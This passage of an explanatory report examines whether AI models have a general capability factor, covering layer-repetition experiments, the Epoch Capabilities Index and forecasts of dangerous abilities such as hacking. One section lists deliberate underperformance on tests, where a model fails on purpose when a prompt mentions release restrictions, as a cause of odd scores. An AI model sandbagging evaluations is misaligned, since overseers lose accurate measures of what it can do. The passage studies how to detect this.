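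Ng chose this block after trying more than 3,000 others. He scored each one on hard arithmetic and on questions about how strongly people in a story would feel certain emotions, hoping that a change that helped with both would also help with other tasks. He then applied the best configuration to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the resulting model to a public leaderboard, where it came first.

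| Benchmark | Original | Seven layers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 |

The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. Ng reports relative changes, which look larger than the changes in points. His 17.72% improvement on MuSR, for instance, is a gain of 3.6 points. The average score rose by 1.1 points.

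He had not used these six benchmarks to choose the block, so they are a reasonable test of whether it helps in general. Five of the six scores rose, though he gives no margins of error. The gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are small enough to be due to chance. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading on the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' data, so a change that raised that factor should have had a large effect on such questions.

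*LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng's follow-up on Qwen3.5-27B, shows how much a search can overstate the benefit of repeating layers. On 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional ones, repeating an 11-layer block raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 and the emotional score by 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ng then retested 397 leading configurations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional ones. The best one repeated eight layers and gained only 0.03 in arithmetic, though it gained 0.10 on emotional questions. The change in questions may explain part of the drop, but when thousands of configurations are tested on a few questions, some of the top scorers will have done well by chance.

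Informal replications have the same problem and also suggest that no single block of layers is best for everything. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, tested 667 configurations of Qwen3-4B on Ng's 32 questions. Scores on emotional questions rose most when the model repeated layers around 7 to 16, while arithmetic scores rose most when it repeated later layers. A Hacker News post, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, reports that repeating three layers of Devstral-24B raised scores on logic, mathematics and programming. Each test had 50 questions, so the rise in programming from 72% to 78% is a difference of three questions.

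More careful experiments found smaller effects. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma-2-2B three times. Repeating any block they tried lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. They think repetition gives layers inputs unlike any in training. When they averaged the repeated output with the original to keep it closer to normal, some scores rose by at most 1.4 points. Llama-3-8B's scores rose on some tests and fell on others.

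*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. Repeating seven layers of Qwen3-8B without such damping reduced its MATH-500 score from 76.3% to 54.0%. The best configuration of Qwen3-32B raised all six scores, but only by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and it made the evaluation take 2.9 times as long. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote improved the MATH-500 score by four to five points, while repeating layers improved it by less than one. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports gains in seven model families, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that repetition consistently helps models whose developers added layers during training. The benefit may therefore depend on how a model was built.

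At best, repeating a model's layers slightly improves several different abilities, probably because the model does more computation before it answers. But this does not explain why ordinary models differ in ability, since each runs its layers only once.

### Training in people

People also improve mainly at what they practice. In a 2010 trial by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 adults did computer exercises in reasoning, memory and attention for six weeks. They got better at the exercises but not at other tests, even those that required similar skills. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training. They found that the training improved scores on other memory tests, but found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with people who had done a different activity.

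Schooling raises intelligence test scores, but the gains may not come from an increase in general ability. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a wider set of tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education improved particular skills directly, rather than through the general factor.

A few weeks of exercises change a person far less than reinforcement learning can change a model, so the comparison between people and models is loose. Still, the human results show that a large general factor can exist even when practice on one task hardly helps with others.

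### Common cause, mutualism and developers' effort

If a single cause governed all abilities and training on mathematics strengthened it, other abilities should keep improving as mathematics does. In these experiments, the broadest gains came from training base models, and they mostly disappeared when the model could already answer questions properly. Process overlap theory explains this pattern better than a single cause does. Failing to give a usable answer limits a model's score on every test, so fixing that failure raises scores across all of them, but the gain cannot be repeated once the failure is fixed. A common cause could still exist if training on one domain did not strengthen it.

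Mutualism implies that learning one skill should make it easier to learn another. Yang and colleagues' two-domain experiment tested this by training some models on a different domain before the domain of interest. Over the 12 combinations, the earlier training lowered the final score by an average of 1.2 points. Only training on mathematics before science and on science before puzzles raised the score by more than a point. This is evidence against strong mutual help late in training, at least in one small model. Abilities may help one another much more during pretraining, when most of them first develop.

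The failures of transfer fit what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, in which developers improve each ability separately. But training on mathematics often improves programming too, which counts against an extreme version of this idea. Developers also do not need transfer to produce a broadly capable model. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 80%, 40% and 95% in those domains, respectively. Models that specialized in one of the three scored 83%, 38% and 88% in their own domains.

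Liu and colleagues' results also show that including an ability in training can protect it. When they trained a model on the box-pushing puzzle, its success rate in WebShop fell by 56% of its original level, but by only 11% if the model had first practiced on examples from WebShop and two other environments. That practice did not include the puzzle, and the model's skill at the puzzle became easier to lose. After training in WebShop, success at the puzzle fell by 36% in the model that had practiced but rose by 2% in the model that had not. Developers may therefore have to keep training a model on any ability they want it to keep.

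## What one capability score can and cannot tell an evaluator

Developers may have to train many abilities separately, but an evaluator comparing finished models can summarize each one with a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index behind Epoch AI's component analysis, provides such a score even for models tested on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and two models have often been tested on few of the same benchmarks.

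### From benchmark scores to one scale

Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The logistic function σ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the expected score rises with capability. It is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

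The capabilities in this table are Ho and colleagues' estimates. The three tests are invented, and each has a slope of 5.

| Model | Easy test (D = 1.0) | Medium test (D = 2.0) | Hard test (D = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (C = 1.77) | 98% | 24% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 (C = 2.09) | over 99% | 61% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (C = 2.65) | over 99% | 96% | 32% |

For GPT-5 on the medium test, C − D is 0.65. Multiplying by 5 gives 3.25, and σ(3.25) is 0.96.

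The formula can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score. Suppose a new model scores 80% on the medium test. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, C − D must be 1.39/5, or 0.28, which makes the model's capability 2.28. The formula then predicts a score of 7% on the hard test, which the model has never taken.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts all the values to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting procedure, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new procedure gives better-justified estimates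 of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

### Why the scale survives missing and saturated tests

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index (ECI), Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two points set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. An ECI of 140 has meaning only relative to other scores, and the index has no maximum.

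A complete grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324, or 19%. Their fit skips the empty cells, whereas Epoch AI estimated the missing scores before its component analysis. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with a third. This requires enough overlap, and Epoch AI publishes a general score only for models with results on at least four benchmarks.

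Saturated tests do little harm for a similar reason. All three models score at least 98% on the easy test in the table, so that test barely separates them, but the medium and hard tests still do. But when nearly every model scores close to zero, as on the newest benchmarks, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

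### Predicting scores and tracking progress

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variance between models. Its typical error across all benchmarks was about 10 percentage points. An evaluator can therefore use the index to roughly estimate how a model would do on a test it has not taken, but not to choose between two models a few points apart.

The index also predicts METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the benchmark collection. The time horizon is the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

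Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Across 100 refits of the index, each with random benchmarks dropped, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so no single benchmark drives the trend. Including sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the estimate to 0.42.

They also found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their detection method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

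Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. A developer can use such a version to score models it has not released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses ECI trends alongside the company's prediction loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Even a clear change in the trend would not show what caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, probably mainly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary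 ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both explanations predict the same change in the trend, so researchers need evidence from inside the company to choose between them.

### Scores that depart from the prediction

Suppose the model with a capability of 2.28 scores 40% on the hard test instead of the predicted 7%. Its residual, the gap between the two, is 33 points, more than three times the typical error. A score of 40% would normally require a capability of 2.72, and the frontier takes about ten months at its average pace to advance from 2.28 to 2.72.

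The differences between models' actual and predicted scores follow patterns. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on it. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

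Specialized training is only one possible cause of a large residual. An evaluator would need further tests to tell it apart from the others.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Specialized training | The model also does unusually well on new or private tests of the same skill. |
| Contamination: the test questions were in the training data | A high score drops when the evaluator rewrites the questions or replaces them with new ones of equal difficulty. |
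| Poor elicitation: the test setup did not bring out what the model can do | A low score rises with clearer instructions, better tools or more time to reason. |
| Deliberate underperformance | A low score rises when the same questions appear in a setting that gives the model no reason to fail. |

The last two are the hardest to separate. Briefly training a model on correct answers could raise its score in either case, so a rise would show that the first score was too low but not why. Deliberate underperformance would be more likely if the model did badly only when the prompt mentioned a consequence, such as a restriction on its release, while the instructions and tools stayed the same. Written reasoning that mentions a plan to fail would be stronger evidence, though a model could underperform deliberately without writing down a plan.

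Residuals can reveal only uneven performance. A model that had seen the answers to every benchmark would get too high a capability estimate, and one that underperformed equally on every test would get too low an estimate, but both would have small residuals. An unusual score also pulls the capability estimate toward itself, especially when a model has only four scores. An evaluator should therefore leave out a suspicious score when estimating the capability used to predict it.

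Ho and colleagues looked for one kind of broad inflation by fitting the index separately to benchmarks that major developers report and to benchmarks they do not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the 0.12-unit difference is not good evidence of gaming. It is also an average over many models, so it cannot rule out inflated scores for any particular one. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively.

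### Does the score measure a capability?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, but it is not a valid measure of height, even though taller people usually weigh more. Kearns questions the general factor's construct validity, objecting that it is mostly a stand-in for model size.

Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on data from 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then added model size as an influence on the abilities, converted the scores to a logistic scale like the one behind the ECI, and found three main factors instead of one, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with common sense, and keeping track of many steps.

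But the conversion alone, without model size, gave almost the same result of 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's adjustment for size therefore does not explain why the factor disappeared. A more direct check removes the effect of size from each task and measures how strongly the remaining differences correlate. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3 out of 19. A large general dimension remained among models of similar size.

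Kearns's three factors also predicted unseen tasks only slightly better than principal components did. They did better in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis is good evidence that the number of factors depends on how researchers transform the scores, but weaker evidence that the general factor is just model size.

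The ADELE team assesses validity by starting with the questions rather than the scores. It rates how demanding each question is on 18 scales, such as attention, abstract thinking and knowledge of a subject. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. With these ratings, an evaluator might discover that a mathematics test is hard mainly because its questions are long and confusing. Unlike a statistical factor, the abilities also keep the same meaning when the sample of models changes. However, the results depend on the ratings, and a question that looks demanding to a person may be easy for a model.

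### Abilities that one number hides

The formula has a single capability score, C, so it predicts that a model with a higher C will do better on every benchmark. The residuals of Claude and Gemini models on code and photographs contradict this, and comparisons between models and people contradict it more strongly. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science questions.

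Researchers have therefore extended the index to four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This version predicts left-out scores much better than the single-ability version does. By its estimates, the best models of mid-2026 were ahead of human experts in scientific knowledge but behind them in fluid intelligence.

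A single capability score leaves out real differences, but it is much easier to estimate than a set of separate abilities, which requires more data than anyone has. One analysis had only 6% of the possible scores, and different runs of it produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on one set only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

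As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. For example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when success required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants. Across all the models, the gap between the rates of solving a group at least once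 and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues included a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed its original version, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The 73% also depends on how many of the prompts involved images. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) points to the same weakness. The best of eight models correctly answered only 65.6% of its visual questions within three attempts, although people can solve them, and the models did worse on some of the seven kinds of perception than on others.

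A weakness that all models share is compatible with a single index, but it still matters in practice. Someone who needs a model to read factory gauges would learn little from an index based mostly on mathematics, code and text questions.

### Why the size of a gap depends on the curve

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on using a logistic curve to relate capability to benchmark scores. On that curve, raising a benchmark score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much added capability as raising it from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two improvements take equal added capability. Both fitted the data about equally well, with the logistic curve accounting for 86.4% of the variance and the straight line for 86.8%.

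More fundamentally, the scores cannot settle whether progress is steady or accelerating, because the same scores fit different capability scales. Suppose we replace every capability C with e^C and change the formula so that it takes the logarithm first. The predicted scores and the order of the models stay the same, but capabilities of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which rise in equal steps, become 2.7, 4.5, 7.4 and 12.2, which rise in growing steps.

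Linking the index to a quantity with natural units helps only partly. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that scale, an increase in task length from one hour to two and an increase from 50 hours to 100 are both worth about 5 points, even though the first adds one hour and the second adds 50. Which increase matters more depends on the evaluator's purpose.

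Ho and colleagues estimate that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users found it less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, and that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Users may also judge progress on a different scale from the one the index uses. Evaluators can rely more safely on rankings and large changes in trend than on ratios between gaps.

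### Uses that would need an internal factor

An evaluator needs only a stable correlation between scores to rank models, fill in missing scores, track progress and flag odd results. An index would work even for the imaginary company with separate modules, until the company changed its habits, for example by training one module much longer than the others.

An evaluator cannot use an index to predict what will happen when someone changes a model. That prediction requires evidence of an internal general factor or of shared parts.

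The same problem arises when a single number serves as a limit on development. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which could make a model much better at writing software without changing that loss. The ECI would register the improvement, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. A cap on the ECI would limit every ability only if no ability could improve much without the others.

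## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from general capability

Developers and governments worry most about a few abilities, including breaking into computers, helping someone build a biological weapon, and automating AI research. Testing for them takes a lot of expert time, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. General capability is easier to measure and extrapolate. If a dangerous ability loads heavily on the general factor, a forecaster can extend the general trend and estimate the dangerous ability from it.

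### From a loading to a range

Put general capability and hacking skill in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. In a one-factor model,

expected hacking skill = loading × general capability,

and the part that general capability does not predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − loading²).

If a model is two standard deviations above average in general capability, and hacking skill has a loading of 0.9 on it, the model's expected hacking skill is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 standard deviations above average. The part of hacking skill that general capability doesn't predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19, or about 0.44. If that part follows a bell curve, 95% of such models fall within 1.96 of these smaller standard deviations, or 0.85, of the expected value, which gives a range of about 0.95 to 2.65.

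| Loading | Expected skill | 95% range | Chance that skill exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.92 | 1.37 to 2.47 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.95 to 2.65 | 32% |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.0 to 2.8 | 20% |
| 0.46 | 0.92 | −0.8 to 2.7 | 11% |

With a loading of 0.7, a model that is far above average in general could be an ordinary hacker or an exceptional one.

These loadings are realistic. Epoch AI found that the rank correlations between its capability index and the index's component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are somewhat too high as estimates for a new test, because each benchmark helps determine the index.

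### Why a threshold can stay undecided

Suppose experts agree that a hacking skill of 2 is dangerous. If hacking skill has a loading of 0.9 on general capability, a forecaster can be 95% confident that a model is below this threshold only if its general capability is under about 1.4. The forecaster can be 95% confident that the model is above the threshold only if its general capability is over about 3.0. If the general capability of the best models rises by one unit a year, the forecaster will be undecided for about 19 months. With a loading of 0.7, the undecided period lasts more than three years.

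The chance that at least one model exceeds the threshold also grows with the number of developers. A single model with a general capability of 2 has a 32% chance of exceeding it. If ten developers each have such a model, and the unpredicted parts of the models' dangerous capability are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 98%. The first dangerous model will therefore probably arrive before a forecaster relying on general capability alone would expect a typical model to be dangerous.

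The correlation is also weaker among the best models, as it is within any narrow range of capability. If the standard deviation of general capability among frontier models is only 0.3 times that across all models, a correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to 0.53 among frontier models.

In practice, the threshold is rarely a number on the same scale as the test scores. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release because of its hacking ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's safety document, the model reached the ceiling on every task-based test of automated AI research. It made one piece of low-level code run 399 times as fast. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than ever before.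 Only one of 18 people in an internal survey thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The tests could no longer help determine whether the model had reached the threshold, however well they correlated with general capability.

The results in biology were also mixed. *Claude Mythos Preview* describes a trial in which people planned virology experiments. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.5 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for those with only the internet. But the model did not reach Anthropic's threshold for helping to produce novel biological or chemical weapons. Experts found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

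### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimates of how strongly dangerous abilities load on a general factor in *Safetywashing*. They scored 26 chat models on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounts for 71% of the variance. They then correlated those scores with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. WMDP was not one of the 12 benchmarks, so the correlation was not inflated by counting WMDP results in the general score.

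| Hazardous knowledge | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper gives these as negative numbers because it gives better scores to models that know less about hazardous topics. The component accounts for 71% of the variance across 12 benchmarks, so an ordinary benchmark typically has a loading of about 0.84. Hazardous knowledge therefore correlated with general capability about as strongly as harmless knowledge did.

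The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range strengthens any correlation. WMDP also resembles several of the ordinary benchmarks in asking multiple-choice questions about specialist subjects. Knowing the next step of a procedure is much easier than carrying out the procedure, so these figures are better evidence about knowledge than about the ability to cause harm.

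### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually estimate one by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 existing models from 21 families instead. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Their method has two steps:

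- capability = θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ from family to family.
- score on a harder task = σ(β × capability + α), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses, and β and α are the same for all families.

One study measured capability with the principal components of models' scores on eight common benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and within each model family it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

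Because the model families share the second formula, a forecaster can fit it to weak models and use it to predict the performance of strong ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. Using only models smaller than Llama 2 7B, they also predicted some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models. Measured on a fine enough scale, those abilities improve smoothly.

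Ruan and colleagues used up to three components rather than a single general factor, and they found that programming skill was the main influence on performance as an agent. A forecast from the general component alone could underestimate a model unusually good at programming.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of existing models and then those of future models, which is harder. For the first task, they took 38 models, fitted S-shaped curves to the older ones and predicted the newer ones' scores on six benchmarks. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from the first principal component of the other benchmarks, 8.0 from Elo ratings (which come from people choosing the better of two anonymous answers), 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date.

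Then they forecast how well agents would do in January 2026. They used Elo ratings because nearly every leading model had one, extended the trend in those ratings, and converted the ratings to scores. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. One forecast assumed a simple scaffold, and the other assumed the best published one.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Outcome |
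|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9%, best score by February 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 100%, Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

The software outcome comes from a newsletter, *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier*. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. The forecast was about six points too high, a good result for a prediction made a year ahead.

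The hacking forecast was less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a page of notes on the model's cyber results. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the result is not strictly comparable with the forecast, but the five omitted challenges could not account for a gap that large.

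Faster general progress could explain the miss, although the software forecast was not also too low. Models may also have improved at hacking in particular, or Anthropic may have used a better scaffold. Two outcomes measured months apart are not enough to choose between these explanations.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would match an expert baseline on RE-Bench, an AI research benchmark, around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and a range of almost eight years is of little use for deciding when to prepare.

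### Where the hacking ability came from

General capability should continue to forecast models' hacking ability if that ability improved because models became better at everything. But if developers trained models to hack, the next jump in that ability will depend on what developers choose to train.

Anthropic favors the general explanation. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the writer doubts this and suspects that Anthropic used serious reinforcement learning aimed at these skills, and that neither a research breakthrough nor larger-scale pretraining was the main cause.

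The Chinese developer Z.ai called the hacking abilities of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 "emergent". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Larger-scale pretraining therefore cannot explain the improvement between the two models.

Outsiders cannot see the training data, so they cannot tell whether it included security tasks. But the developers describe heavy training in software and autonomous work, not equal progress in every subject, and a model that can find and fix a bug has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Hacking may therefore depend on a narrower factor for software skill as well as on the general factor. This would fit Ruan and colleagues' finding about programming, and it suggests that coding tests would forecast hacking better than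 a general index does.

Two companies also made similar progress at about the same time. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) discusses the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A secret technique at one company would not explain this similarity, but both companies may have emphasized the same kind of training.

### How far behind open-weight models are

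Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so forecasters want to know how soon such models will match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. If hacking ability followed general capability exactly, open-weight models would be equally far behind on both.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Raschka put the gap in general capability at 93 days, or about three months. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general benchmarks and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it.

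Barry and Raschka used different indices and different models, so the difference between these figures does not measure how far hacking departs from general capability. Raschka's leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on November 4, after Barry's estimate. The figures also depend on the date of the count. Kimi was 64 days behind on the day of its release and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

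Epoch AI's own general index allows a closer comparison. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the index. This suggests a real but smaller difference of two or three months. Other measurements make even that uncertain:

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
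| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |

The additional figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, which covers the Lyptus study. The cyber gaps are mostly longer than the general ones, but the longest gap in the table concerns furniture, so a seven-month gap is not unique to hacking.

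CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2. It judged the model similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. The measured gap can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* reports gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

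A gap in months also does not show whether a model is dangerous. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

### What would break a forecast

A new training method can change how fast general capability grows or how strongly an ability depends on it. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through pretraining, and warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster. The general trend has since shifted again. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

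A model that lacks one necessary skill can do badly at a task, then improve suddenly once it gains that skill. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. If success at one step does not affect the others, the whole attack works 8% of the time. If the developer raises the success rate on the weakest step to 80%, the attack works 65% of the time, although the model's average score on many other tests may hardly change. The weaknesses that experts found in Mythos Preview's biological plans could be a bottleneck of this kind. A smooth trend in biological knowledge would not predict when a model will overcome them.

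Tools and running time also change what the same model can do. Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model got 62%. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of cyber tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, measured by how long the tasks take people. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

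Safeguards can have the opposite effect, making a model's score understate its ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 routes cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and so performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. Claude Mythos 5, which does not reroute them, scores far higher on tests such as developing exploits. A forecaster who treated Fable 5's score as its ability would wrongly conclude that hacking ability had stopped rising with general capability, when the safeguard had only restricted access to that ability.

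A loading describes the models in the sample, so a forecaster who estimates it from general-purpose chatbots should not expect it to hold for a small model trained only to find security flaws.

### Compute thresholds

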